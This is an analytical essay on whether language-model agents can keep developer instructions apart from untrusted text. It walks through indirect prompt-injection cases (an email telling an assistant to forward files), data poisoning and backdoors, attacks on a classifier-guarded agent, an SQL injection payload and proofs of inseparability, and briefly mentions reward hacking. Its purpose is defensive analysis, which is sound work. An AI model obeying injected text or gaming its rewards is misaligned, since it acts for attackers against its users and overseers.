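# Whether AI architectures can have integrity or must have it added from outside

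## What integrity means and why AI systems are said to lack it

Computer security traditionally protects three properties of information. Confidentiality means only the right people can read it, availability means they can access it when they need it, and integrity means it is correct and nobody has improperly altered it. Engineers have long-standing, ordinary tools for integrity, such as checksums, digital signatures and the undo button. AI systems built on language models make integrity a problem again because they take in text from strangers and act on it.

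In their October 2025 essay for *IEEE Security & Privacy*, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security researcher Bruce Schneier turned this into a question about design. They asked "whether the architecture permits integrity at all", which they considered a deeper question than whether engineers could add it. They were pessimistic about 2025's systems but left some room for better ones. How far they are right depends a good deal on what "integrity" and "architecture" mean.

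### What a language model receives

A large language model (LLM) is a trained network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next: P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again until the reply is complete. Everything that shapes the reply must be either in the network's parameters, which are fixed by training, or in the tokens t₁ to tₙ.

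An assistant that summarises email might have standing instructions from its developer, called the system text, to be brief, flag anything urgent and never reveal passwords. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software fetches the messages, some from colleagues and some from people the user has never met. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes how typical systems then join all of this text end to end in a single context window, the stretch of tokens that the model processes at once. Markers show where the system text stops and where an email starts, but the markers are tokens too, and they influence the model's predictions but do not strictly constrain them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that models do not reliably track these markers, and that text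 can carry the user's authority merely because it sounds like the user's.

Now suppose that a stranger's email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address. The user wanted the assistant to read that sentence, and perhaps report it. If the assistant obeys it, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection. It is called indirect because the text arrived in a document and the stranger never had access to the assistant. The developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the day after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would abandon the translation if the passage told it to. Willison traced the weakness to the way developers joined instructions and data into a single prompt, and hoped for an interface that would take them as separate parameters.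 By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

An agent can do more damage than an assistant that can only write summaries, which will at worst write a bad one. In Willison's later definition (2025), an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model emits text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the tool and appends the result to the token sequence, and then the model runs again. If the email assistant has a tool for sending mail, the stranger's sentence can cause it to send some. Each tool result also brings in more outside text. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adds two further sources of trouble: long-term memory, which can preserve planted text beyond the session, and tool descriptions, which may come from third parties.

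### The argument through the loop

John Boyd, a colonel in the US Air Force, described a fighter pilot's decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Raghavan and Schneier borrow the loop because an AI agent also repeats these steps in an environment that keeps changing. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their instruments, because physics limited what a radar return could show and tampering with an instrument required physical access to it. An agent that reads email has less reason to trust its input, because anyone can write anything in an email.

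Nothing authenticates what comes in at the observing step. The email assistant takes its input from an inbox that strangers can write to. Raghavan and Schneier place prompt injection at this step, along with inputs that fool a vision system, such as a sticker on a road sign.

Orientation is what the model already has from its training and stored context when it reads the inbox. An attacker can alter this through data poisoning, which means planting material in training data, or in a store of documents that the system searches, to change how the system behaves later. Poisoned training data can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Poisoning in training changes the network's parameters, whereas an injection leaves them unchanged and works through the text the model is processing at the time. An attacker might plant the material years before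 anyone uses it.

The model decides by computing probabilities, so the same inbox may lead to different actions on different runs. Under this step, Raghavan and Schneier list attacks through further training, as well as misaligned objectives and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the designers wanted). The last two don't quite fit an argument about adversaries. If an assistant has learned to please its raters with confident summaries, nobody planted that fault, and a defence against injection would not fix it.

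Finally the assistant acts, and each tool call relies on the earlier steps without verifying them. A mail tool can check that an address is well formed, but not that the user wanted to write to it. The results then enter the next round. A planted sentence can persist in the chat history and may survive when the history is summarized, while wiping the history loses the context that made the assistant useful. Raghavan and Schneier compare this to Ken Thompson's 1984 compiler attack, in which a corrupted tool keeps corrupting what it builds.

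They also tie these vulnerabilities to usefulness, since attackers use the same access that makes these systems valuable. An assistant that never opened a stranger's mail would be safe from strangers but much less useful. In their summary, today's agents "observe the Internet, orient via statistics, decide probabilistically, and act without verification".

But those phrases describe two different things. Orienting by statistics and deciding by probability are properties of the trained network. Observing the open Internet and acting without verification are choices that the builders of the surrounding software could make differently.

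### Four claims that evidence could overturn

The essay is short and polemical, and several of its strongest sentences are assertions. They are more useful when treated as falsifiable claims.

The claim that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of tokens accurately describes how mainstream models receive their input. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that inside the model there is only ever a next token. The implications are still open. Training might make a model behave as though the marks were binding, even against an attacker who knows how the training went, or somebody might build a model with a second input channel to carry the marks. Either result would weaken the claim, but only a guarantee that content classed as data cannot act as an instruction (instruction-data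 separation) would overturn it. Bhattarai and Vu offer a proof that training on a single stream cannot supply this guarantee.

Raghavan and Schneier also hold that every proposed fix gives attackers a new route. If developers fence off the data with delimiters, attackers write delimiters. If developers train the model to rank some sources above others, attackers claim the higher rank. If they add a second model, attackers can target that too. One good counterexample would refute the claim that every fix does this, and a fix can open a new route and still leave the attacker worse off. David C, though not optimistic, says that marking data sections can make injection harder, but he warns against blocking known bad phrases, since attackers can keep rewording them. The test of a fix is whether it lowers the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, against attackers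 who know about the fix. The claim fits only fixes that rely on the model to respect a boundary. If the developer removes the mail-sending tool whenever a stranger's message is in the sequence, no wording in the message can restore it.

In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), Willison had already claimed that AI cannot check AI, and rejected running a classifier over the input or output to catch attacks. Raghavan and Schneier's reason is that the checker works by the same mechanism as the thing it checks, so whatever fools one may fool the other. One could test this by measuring whether a checker fails in the same cases as the model it guards, and whether an attacker can make both fail at once.

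Recent evidence weakens the strongest form of the claim. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. Willison's posts on prompt injection (2026) relay Anthropic's figures from August. Trajectory Labs, a firm commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against three current models running auto mode. In a separate study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command that the experimenters had slipped in among the permission prompts; auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking tired people to click "OK", but he wanted independent confirmation. Later that month he reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success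 rate for an attack on auto mode, although the attack misled the agent about its environment rather than relying on the model to follow planted instructions.

No failures in 720 attempts is an impressive result, but the attempts reused 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 4%. Attackers also look for a scenario that works rather than choosing one at random. So an AI checker can evidently be worth having, but the claim still holds if it is about guarantees.

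That matters for the claim that a system can have only two of fast, smart and secure. Raghavan and Schneier reason that a fast and smart system has no time to verify its inputs, that a fast and secure one must have deliberately limited abilities, and that a smart and secure one must check everything slowly, because AI cannot do the checking. If AI could do even part of the checking reliably, the third case would be weaker. They also set no threshold for any of the three words, so a defender of the claim could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the system was not really smart. A fair test would fix the measures beforehand: the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes (its utility), the added delay, and either a proof of security or a success rate under determined attack.

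The argument is less certain than its most striking lines suggest. Even the original essay says that such loops and integrity "aren't fundamentally opposed". A follow-up in *IEEE Spectrum*, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), calls prompt injection unsolvable but, a paragraph later, leaves open whether anyone can build an immune LLM that processes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel. It attributes current models' overconfidence to training choices, and their lack of any reflex to stop and ask to poor engineering, but argues that resistance to injection needs fundamental scientific advances. It also softens the trilemma to one we "probably" face. Its example of a sensible trade-off is a drive-through ordering system that handles only food-related language and passes everything else to a manager.

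### How much "integrity" covers

In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), Schneier defines integrity in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means that nobody tampers with data in transit or in storage. Changing a bank balance or deleting an allergy from a medical record violates it. In the broad sense, it means that data is correct from collection, through every use and transformation, until deletion, so honest mistakes also count as failures.

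Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer widened the definition further. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025) includes accuracy, completeness and quality over time. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) divides integrity into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity means that information flows in ways that fit the setting in which people gave it. A smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising profiles can violate it even if its data is accurate. At the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting, in March 2026, Schneier counted the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as an integrity failure although no attacker was involved, according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026). He also called for a hard separation between content and command in AI.

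The narrow sense of integrity does not cover prompt injection. The stranger's email reached the assistant unaltered and would have passed a signature or checksum test, yet the assistant still did what the stranger wanted. This counts as an integrity failure only if integrity also covers how data influences actions. But the broad sense also requires accuracy, which no security mechanism has ever delivered by itself. A workable definition between the two is that data and actions are correct and nobody has improperly influenced them, from collection through use. Even with this definition, it helps to specify which part is required.

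### The model, the system and the content

Someone who wants an email assistant with integrity may want the model itself to separate instructions from data. The trained network would then never treat an email's text as an instruction, whatever the email contained.

Integrity can also mean only that the assistant never does anything forbidden, whatever happens inside the model. Bhattarai and Vu aim for this and call it authorization integrity. In their design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, an ordinary program checks the proposal against a policy, and trusted code carries out only what the policy allows. The stranger's email can still lead the model to propose sending the files, but the policy doesn't allow it, so the files aren't sent. Bhattarai and Vu note that this is not safety in general, since a user with permission to send mail can send harmful mail.

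A further wish is that the summary be true, and neither of these supplies it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, help to show where the gap lies. They want every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, data to flow only where its provenance (the record of where it came from) allows, and tools to do only what they declare. They add a property that they call judgment integrity. If q is the user's request, d the outside data and J the agent's decision, then for any insertion δ that should make no difference to the right answer,

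J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

A supplier who writes that experts everywhere regard the firm as the best in its field has inserted such a δ. If the assistant then recommends that supplier, judgment integrity has failed even though the assistant made no forbidden tool call. Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL, a design that derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, fully enforces their instruction and data-flow properties but not judgment integrity. The equation is also hard to apply outside simple cases because it requires knowing the right answer, and people disagree about matters such as which emails are urgent. None of these properties guarantees truth, since a faithful summary of a colleague's message will repeat any mistake in it, such as the wrong time for a meeting.

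"Architecture" is similarly ambiguous. Raghavan and Schneier are describing the model when they say that nothing marks the privileges of tokens, but their statement that agents act without verification describes the system, meaning the model and the software, tools, permissions and people around it. This also explains how Ottenheimer and Schneier could write in August 2025 that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist, two months before Raghavan and Schneier doubted that the architecture permitted it. The tools that Ottenheimer and Schneier list, such as signatures, formal verification and compartments, mostly belong to the system.

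The choice between integrity that the architecture permits and integrity that somebody adds is questionable. David C recommends safeguards that contain no language model and that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an email assistant that has opened a stranger's message can no longer send mail for the user. The rule is an addition to the model, since it changes none of the parameters, but it gives the user a different product, one that cannot answer routine mail from strangers unaided. The structure of the token stream does not determine whether people would accept that limitation.

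## How earlier computer systems came to separate instructions from data

Raghavan and Schneier write that integrity "isn't a feature you add; it's an architecture you choose". Engineers have faced that choice before. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in one memory, and early web applications sent commands and data to their databases in one string of text. In both cases attackers learned to pass data off as instructions, and engineers had to add a separation to systems already in wide use. A fairly small change was enough for databases, but the work on computer memory has taken about three decades so far and is still going on.

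### One memory for code and data

A computer's memory holds numbers, and nothing in a number shows whether it is part of a program or part of somebody's name. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction and executes whatever is stored there. When a program calls a function, it saves a return address, the place where it should resume afterwards. The return address goes on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's variables.

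Suppose a C function sets aside a 64-byte buffer for a visitor's name. C does not check lengths, so if the programmer forgot to check and the visitor sends 100 bytes, the last 36 overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer, which may include the return address. If it does, the processor jumps to an address the visitor supplied when the function finishes. In the classic form of this attack, called a buffer overflow, that address pointed back into the buffer, where the visitor had put a small program instead of a name.

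Security researchers had flagged the danger by 1972, according to the timeline in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026). The Morris worm made it notorious in 1988. Cowan recalls in *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective* that attackers still made little use of it until a magazine article explained the method in August 1996. He adds that the advice to validate all input already dated back to the 1960s.

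*StackGuard* (1998), which Crispin Cowan helped write, describes one of the first remedies, a change to the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). Each function places a random value, called a canary, between its buffers and the return address, and checks the value before returning. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary on the way. According to the paper's abstract, this "virtually eliminates" the vulnerability. Cowan was more careful in a message to the Bugtraq mailing list (1997), conceding that StackGuard protected only the return address and stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain. He also quoted an older case from Steve Bellovin, in which an early version of Unix stored the flag recording that a user had logged in next to an input buffer, so an overflow could change the flag without touching a return address.

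Non-executable memory comes closest to a true separation. The processor keeps permissions for each page of memory, and the operating system sets them so that a page is writable or executable but never both. The visitor's 100 bytes go into a writable page, and the processor will not run them whatever they contain. Bhattarai and Vu point out that processors do not guess from the bytes whether memory is executable. AMD introduced the hardware in 2003, and it barely slows programs.

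Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. They overwrote return addresses with the addresses of fragments of that code, and chained the fragments together to get the behaviour they wanted (return-oriented programming). *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) points out that no policy can stop an attack at the point where these fragments run, because a program must be able to execute its own code. Browsers also weaken the rule because they compile scripts into machine code at run time, writing to memory pages that they later execute.

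An attacker has to know where a fragment is to reuse it. Address randomisation makes this harder by loading the parts of a program at unpredictable places. 32-bit machines had so few possible places that attackers could guess the right one, and on any machine a second bug that reveals an address can undo the protection. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that researchers needed more than a decade to show that randomising code could not stop its reuse.

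With control-flow integrity, the compiler works out which jump destinations the source code allows and inserts a check before each jump whose target the program computes as it runs. This blocks much return-oriented programming, but it would not have protected the Unix login flag, because changing the flag sends the program down a path that its source code permits.

Memory-safe languages prevent the overflow. Rust does much of the checking when a program compiles, and Java does more of it while the program runs. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code is a thousandth of that in its C and C++ code. In 2025 these vulnerabilities fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Their number had already dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The thousandfold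 ratio compares different programs, written by different people at different times, so Rust may not explain the whole gap, but only a lot of confounding could explain one that large. However, Jacobs and colleagues describe how moving only parts of a C program with control-flow integrity into Rust can reopen the attack, because the remaining C code can overwrite an address that the Rust code then uses unchecked.

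Safe languages were available for most of this time. Java appeared in 1995, a year before the article that Cowan blames for the wave of attacks. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues called abandoning C and C++ the most obvious solution, but an unrealistic one given the billions of lines already written. Defences for existing code also rarely gain wide adoption if they slow programs by more than about 10%. SoftBound, a tool that adds bounds checks to existing C programs, came with a formal proof that it detects every out-of-bounds access, provided that it covers every module, but it slowed programs by 67% on average and was not deployed.

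Raghavan and Schneier's claim only partly fits this history. Engineers added page permissions to an existing architecture, and many old programs benefited without being rewritten. But each addition blocked one step of the attack, and removing the underlying bug meant writing programs in a different language.

### Commands and data in one query

A shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name. The application holds a half-written command in SQL, the language that most databases use, and pastes in whatever the customer types:

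`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '[name]'`

This works for Alice. Mr O'Brien gets an error, because the apostrophe in his name closes the quotation and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. A less innocent visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, and the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Since 'a' always equals 'a', every row meets the condition and the visitor sees everybody's orders.

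Many developers tried to clean the input. Deleting apostrophes corrupts names like O'Brien and doesn't help where the query expects a number, because the attacker has no quotation marks to break out of. Blocking the word OR rejects addresses in Portland, OR. Putting an escape character before each apostrophe works better, but it can fail if the filter and the database use different character encodings or a developer misses one field among hundreds. Text that one page stored safely can also change the meaning of a query when another page inserts it later. All these filters depend on developers correctly predicting how the database will interpret text chosen by an attacker.

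Parameterised queries make the prediction unnecessary. The application first sends the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database parses this and fixes its structure, which is to look in a particular table and compare a particular column with one value. It takes the customer's text only after that, as the value for the gap. If the text is `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. David C explains that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction.

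Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only where developers use them. A placeholder can take a value but not the name of a table or column, so some developers still paste text into the query for those. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010, after which better defaults made it rare in websites. It can still do serious harm. In 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. Parameterised queries also don't check whether data is true, so they will store a false delivery address.

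Two features of SQL made the repair easy. SQL is a formal language, so the database can determine exactly where a command ends and a value begins. The developer also knows the structure of the query before a user enters any data. Developers could therefore fix their applications one query at a time and keep the same database.

### Two models of integrity

Page permissions and parameterised queries do not protect against data that causes harm without being executed as instructions, such as the login flag or the false address. Two older models do, because they define integrity in terms of who and what may influence an action.

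Kenneth Biba, in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gave every running program s and every piece of data o an integrity level, i(s) or i(o). Under his strict policy,

s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s), and s may write o only if i(s) ≥ i(o).

A program that pays invoices would have a high integrity level and a stranger's email a low one. The program may not read the email, and no program running at the email's level may write to the payment records. Low-integrity data therefore cannot influence a high-integrity action. The rules mirror those that military systems used to stop secrets from flowing down to people without clearance.

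Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark. A program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the data it has read:

i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).

The rule about a model's privileges that David C repeats from Willison and Bista is almost the same as this policy and has the same drawback. Levels can only fall, so a program that reads widely soon cannot do anything important. Windows has had integrity levels since 2007, but by default it enforces only the rule about writing, so ordinary programs can still read files from the Internet. Labels for the data that AI agents handle come from the same idea.

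David Clark and David Wilson drew on accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Companies kept reliable books long before computers, even though clerks made mistakes and sometimes stole. Clark and Wilson attributed this to two practices. In a well-formed transaction, a clerk can change data only through a procedure that keeps the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching every debit with a credit. Under separation of duty, different people handle the parts of one operation. For example, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, a third records the invoice, and the firm pays only if the records agree.

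Their model turns these practices into rules for a computer. The system keeps a list of triples (user, procedure, data) and permits only those combinations. People certify in advance that each procedure leaves valid data valid, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure also writes to a log that nobody can erase. A procedure that accepts data from outside, such as something a clerk types in, must turn it into a valid record or reject it, and the certifier has to establish that it does so for every possible input. Biba's strict policy has no such way for outside data to gain trust. A later term for this step is endorsement, an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a given use.

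A language model can fill the clerk's role fairly well. It can propose a payment, and an ordinary procedure can check the proposal against the order and the delivery record, so the books stay correct even when the model makes a mistake. Two parts of the scheme transfer less well. Separation of duty depends on the clerks not all failing together, and two copies of one model that read the same email may well do so. The rule about outside data also requires a definition of valid input. Amounts and dates have one, but it's hard to think of one for free-text email that would accept every honest message and reject every manipulative one.

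### Trust in the tools

Biba, Clark and Wilson all assume that the programs that enforce their rules are trustworthy. Ken Thompson challenged that assumption in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He described a compiler with two hidden behaviours. When it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a password that only he knew. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted both behaviours again. Thompson could then delete every trace of them from the source, so that anyone who inspected it would find nothing. Rebuilding the compiler from that source would still produce the corrupted version, because the corrupted compiler had to be used to build it.

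David A. Wheeler answered with diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then with a formal proof in his 2009 dissertation. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T a second compiler from a different origin. One compiles s with T to get a new compiler X, and then compiles s with X to get Y:

X = T(s), Y = X(s).

Compiling A's source code, s, with compiler T produces X, which will not match A because T generates different machine instructions. But if A does what its source code specifies, X and A carry out the same source code, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with X produces Y. Since A was built by compiling s with itself, Y should equal A bit for bit. If it doesn't, something is wrong with A or with the procedure.

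The method works only if T does not contain the same hidden behaviour, though T may have other faults. The published source must be complete, T must be able to compile it, and the compilation must give the same result each time. The computer that makes the comparison must also report the result correctly. Even then, a match proves only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source.

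A trained model's parameters correspond roughly to the executable, its data and training code to the source, and its training run to the compilation. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that an auditor can repeat a training run exactly, even on a different type of graphics processor, if the trainer records how certain numbers were rounded. They did this for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Repeating a run exactly can expose a trainer who secretly altered it.

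It falls well short of what Wheeler achieved, however, and no full counterpart to his test seems to exist for trained models. His test is strong because a second compiler of independent origin produces the same bits. Two different training programs given the same data produce different parameters, and no specification determines which are right, so nothing can be learned from a mismatch. Reading the training text does not help much either, because nobody can read trillions of words, and a passage planted to create a backdoor need not look like one.

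Raghavan and Schneier's comparison with Thompson suits backdoors in a model's parameters, but it suits an agent's chat history less well. A sentence planted in the history remains in readable text, though it may be hard to recognise. An operator can also go back to a copy from before the sentence arrived, whereas Thompson's victims had no clean compiler to go back to.

### How far the comparison holds

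Around 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025 David C of the NCSC considered the comparison dangerous because it can lead developers to the wrong defences. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in queries. He finds no such distinction inside a language model.

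He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore argues that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should not use a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

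Part of this argument would once have applied to computer memory, because nothing in the bytes themselves distinguishes code from data either. Engineers stored labels for code and data outside the bytes and built processors that enforce them. The lack of a distinction in the token stream therefore doesn't by itself settle whether an AI architecture can have integrity. David C makes a stronger point, that current defences add the distinction to a technology that does not make it. A model learns from examples to follow such labels, whereas a processor's circuits enforce page permissions for every possible input.

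Marking text as data is easier than controlling how its meaning affects a system. A database can compare O'Brien's name with a million others without acting on what the name means. A model summarising an email has to let the email's meaning affect what it writes, and the user may even want it to follow some of the email's instructions, such as a request to confirm by Friday. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, gives the example of an agent that learns to use a service from its documentation. Banning all instructions in data would make that agent useless. Control-flow integrity can tell permitted jumps from forbidden ones because the program exists before it runs. An agent's task, however, comes from a user's loosely worded request and changes along the way, and the paper finds no equivalent policy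 for agents.

It also warns that separation would probably not be enough. An agent that follows no outside instructions can still take a false account number from an invoice and pass it to a payment tool. As with the old login flag, the program does what its owner intended, but with data that an attacker chose.

The fix used in databases applies best to a model's tool calls, because a tool call, like SQL, has a formal structure. A developer can choose which tool will run before any email arrives and let the email supply only a value, which ordinary code can check against a list of approved accounts. The experience with filtering also applies, because filters on prompts face the same problem as filters on SQL and must cover a far larger language.

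The time these earlier fixes took is a less certain guide to how long AI will take. David C fears a repeat of the decade of breaches before websites adopted parameterised queries, because companies are again building a technology into everything before dealing with its flaw. But much of the delay over memory safety came from C programs that stay in service for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months. A model that really separated instructions from data would have less of a legacy to displace than Rust had, if somebody could build one as useful as current models. Pant and colleagues also compare AI defences with memory safety, though only as an explanation and not as part of their proof. They match filters with canaries, and a separate channel for instructions with non-executable memory. Their table lists only a hypothetical counterpart to memory-safe languages, which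 they mark as open.

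## Proofs that a model reading one stream of text cannot guarantee the separation

Several papers since 2025 offer proofs that neither training a language model nor placing a filter around it can guarantee that it keeps a developer's instructions separate from a stranger's email. If the proofs are correct, developers should not expect training to end prompt injection and should enforce the separation somewhere else. That is probably good advice, but the proofs support it less firmly than the papers suggest.

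### The inseparability theorem

A model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it looks up in a table. The lookup doesn't depend on who wrote the token, so "send" gets the same vector in the developer's instructions as in an email. Each layer then updates every vector using the vectors that came before it. Researchers call the updated vectors contextual representations because they reflect the earlier text as well as the token.

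In June 2026, Pant and colleagues set out to prove that models built this way cannot guarantee a property that they call semantic-faithful control. Let s be the developer's instructions, u the untrusted text, and Y(s‖u) the probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions after reading s followed by u. Let Π keep only the control decisions, which are whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. The model has semantic-faithful control if, for any s and any two untrusted texts u and u′ with the same meaning,

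Π Y(s‖u) = Π Y(s‖u′).

Suppose the email assistant refuses when a message asks it in plain English to forward the user's files. It must be exactly as likely to refuse when the message spells the request with look-alike letters from another alphabet or adds a meaningless string at the end. Pant and colleagues deliberately define "same meaning" narrowly, to cover only changes of encoding like these. A broader definition would make the property harder to achieve.

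The proof starts with how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the vectors. Say that half the vectors come from each source, and that a vector z has probability p(z) if the source is trusted and q(z) if it is untrusted. The best guesser always names the source that makes z more likely. This guesser is wrong whenever z came from the less likely source, so the total probability of error is

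P = ½ Σ min(p(z), q(z)).

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no vector can come from both sources. For any two numbers, |p − q| = p + q − 2 min(p, q). Since p and q each sum to 1, it follows that Σ min(p(z), q(z)) = 1 − TV, and so

P = ½(1 − TV).

If TV is 0.98, the best possible guesser is wrong ½ × 0.02 = 1% of the time. The error is zero only if TV is exactly 1. An average over ordinary text may also understate the problem, because an attacker can look for text whose vectors fall where the two sources overlap. Pant and colleagues expect the error to approach 50%, which is pure guessing, as the attacker's computing budget grows, but they acknowledge they have not proved this.

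The next step concerns attention, the operation by which a model gathers information from earlier tokens. At the position where the model is about to choose its next token, each layer computes a weighted sum over the trusted positions T and the untrusted positions U:

h = Σ_T αⱼ W hⱼ + Σ_U αⱼ W hⱼ.

Here hⱼ is the vector at position j, W is a matrix fixed by training, and the weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1. If 30% of the weight falls on the email, the email supplies 30% of the mixture. The same mixture feeds the wording of the summary and the decision to call a tool. A model that gave the email no weight couldn't summarise it, so in any useful assistant of this design the email can affect whether the model calls a tool.

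Finally, anyone can reword a request in endless ways, but training covers only a finite number of them. A model that behaves correctly on those may still behave incorrectly on the rest, unless its architecture forces it to treat every version alike. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control, and therefore that none can prevent every prompt injection.

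### Gaps in the proof

The formula for P is standard statistics, but it gives an error above zero only if the trusted and untrusted vectors overlap. They clearly do in the embedding table. Pant and colleagues compared leaked and published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on which model's vocabulary they used. But contextual representations also encode a token's position and surrounding words, so training might push trusted and untrusted text into entirely separate regions, which Pant and colleagues assume does not happen.

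They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They took 300 system-prompt texts and 300 user messages, averaged the vectors in each text, and measured the gap between the two groups with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. The gap was 0.61 at the embeddings, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer, which they interpret as overlap throughout. The statistic can't establish overlap, because it can be small for two groups that lie close together without sharing any points. The texts also differed in subject and style, so some of the measured gap may reflect those differences rather than who had the authority to give instructions.

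The overlap may matter less than its place in the proof implies. Pant and colleagues point out that a model could identify exactly where each token came from by its position and still let the email influence a tool call. The proof therefore depends mostly on the argument about finite training.

That argument is correct, and it applies to nearly every program that learns from examples. But in the last step of the main proof, Pant and colleagues conclude that the equation fails on an untested version because training cannot certify the model's behaviour there. This doesn't follow. An engineer who has tested a multiplication circuit on a thousand pairs of numbers has not certified the other pairs, yet the circuit may multiply all of them correctly, and the engineer can prove that it does by analysing the design. Nobody can currently do the same for semantic-faithful control in a large language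 model. That is a serious limitation of current methods, but it doesn't show that such control is impossible.

Semantic-faithful control is also a poor measure of resistance to prompt injection. It requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, so a model would violate it if an extra space in an email raised the probability of forwarding the files from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. But a model that forwards the files whenever an email asks, however the email encodes the request, satisfies the property, because the definition allows the meaning of untrusted text to affect control decisions. Since a model can resist injection in practice without having the property, a proof that nobody can guarantee the property does not by itself show that nobody can prevent injection.

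Pant and colleagues ran a small test of behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the instructions for a financial adviser and tried five known kinds of injection on each. Both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and tone of the replies, but Pant and colleagues concede that this does not violate their strict definition. Better evidence for their case comes from Andy Zou and colleagues, who found in 2023 that adding apparently meaningless strings to harmful requests could turn refusals into compliance in several models. Real models have therefore lacked semantic-faithful control, but this can't prove that every possible model must lack it.

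### Designs outside the theorem

Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce the separation by construction. One such design gives the developer's instructions and the email to separate encoders, which are networks that process them independently and exchange information only through a narrow interface. If the email's encoder can pass on only a date, a persuasive email can make that date wrong but can't pass on an instruction. The theorem doesn't apply because the two texts never share a stream of computation.

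A hard attention mask keeps a single network but sets some of its attention weights to zero. The positions that compute the tool decision cannot attend to the email, so the sum over U vanishes from that decision, while other positions can still attend to the email and write the summary. The mask must also block indirect routes, because the email still influences the tool decision if those positions attend to a later position that has attended to the email.

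With an external policy engine, such as the one Bhattarai and Vu propose, the network stays the same but ordinary software makes the final decision on each tool call. The theorem does not apply to that decision because the shared network no longer makes it.

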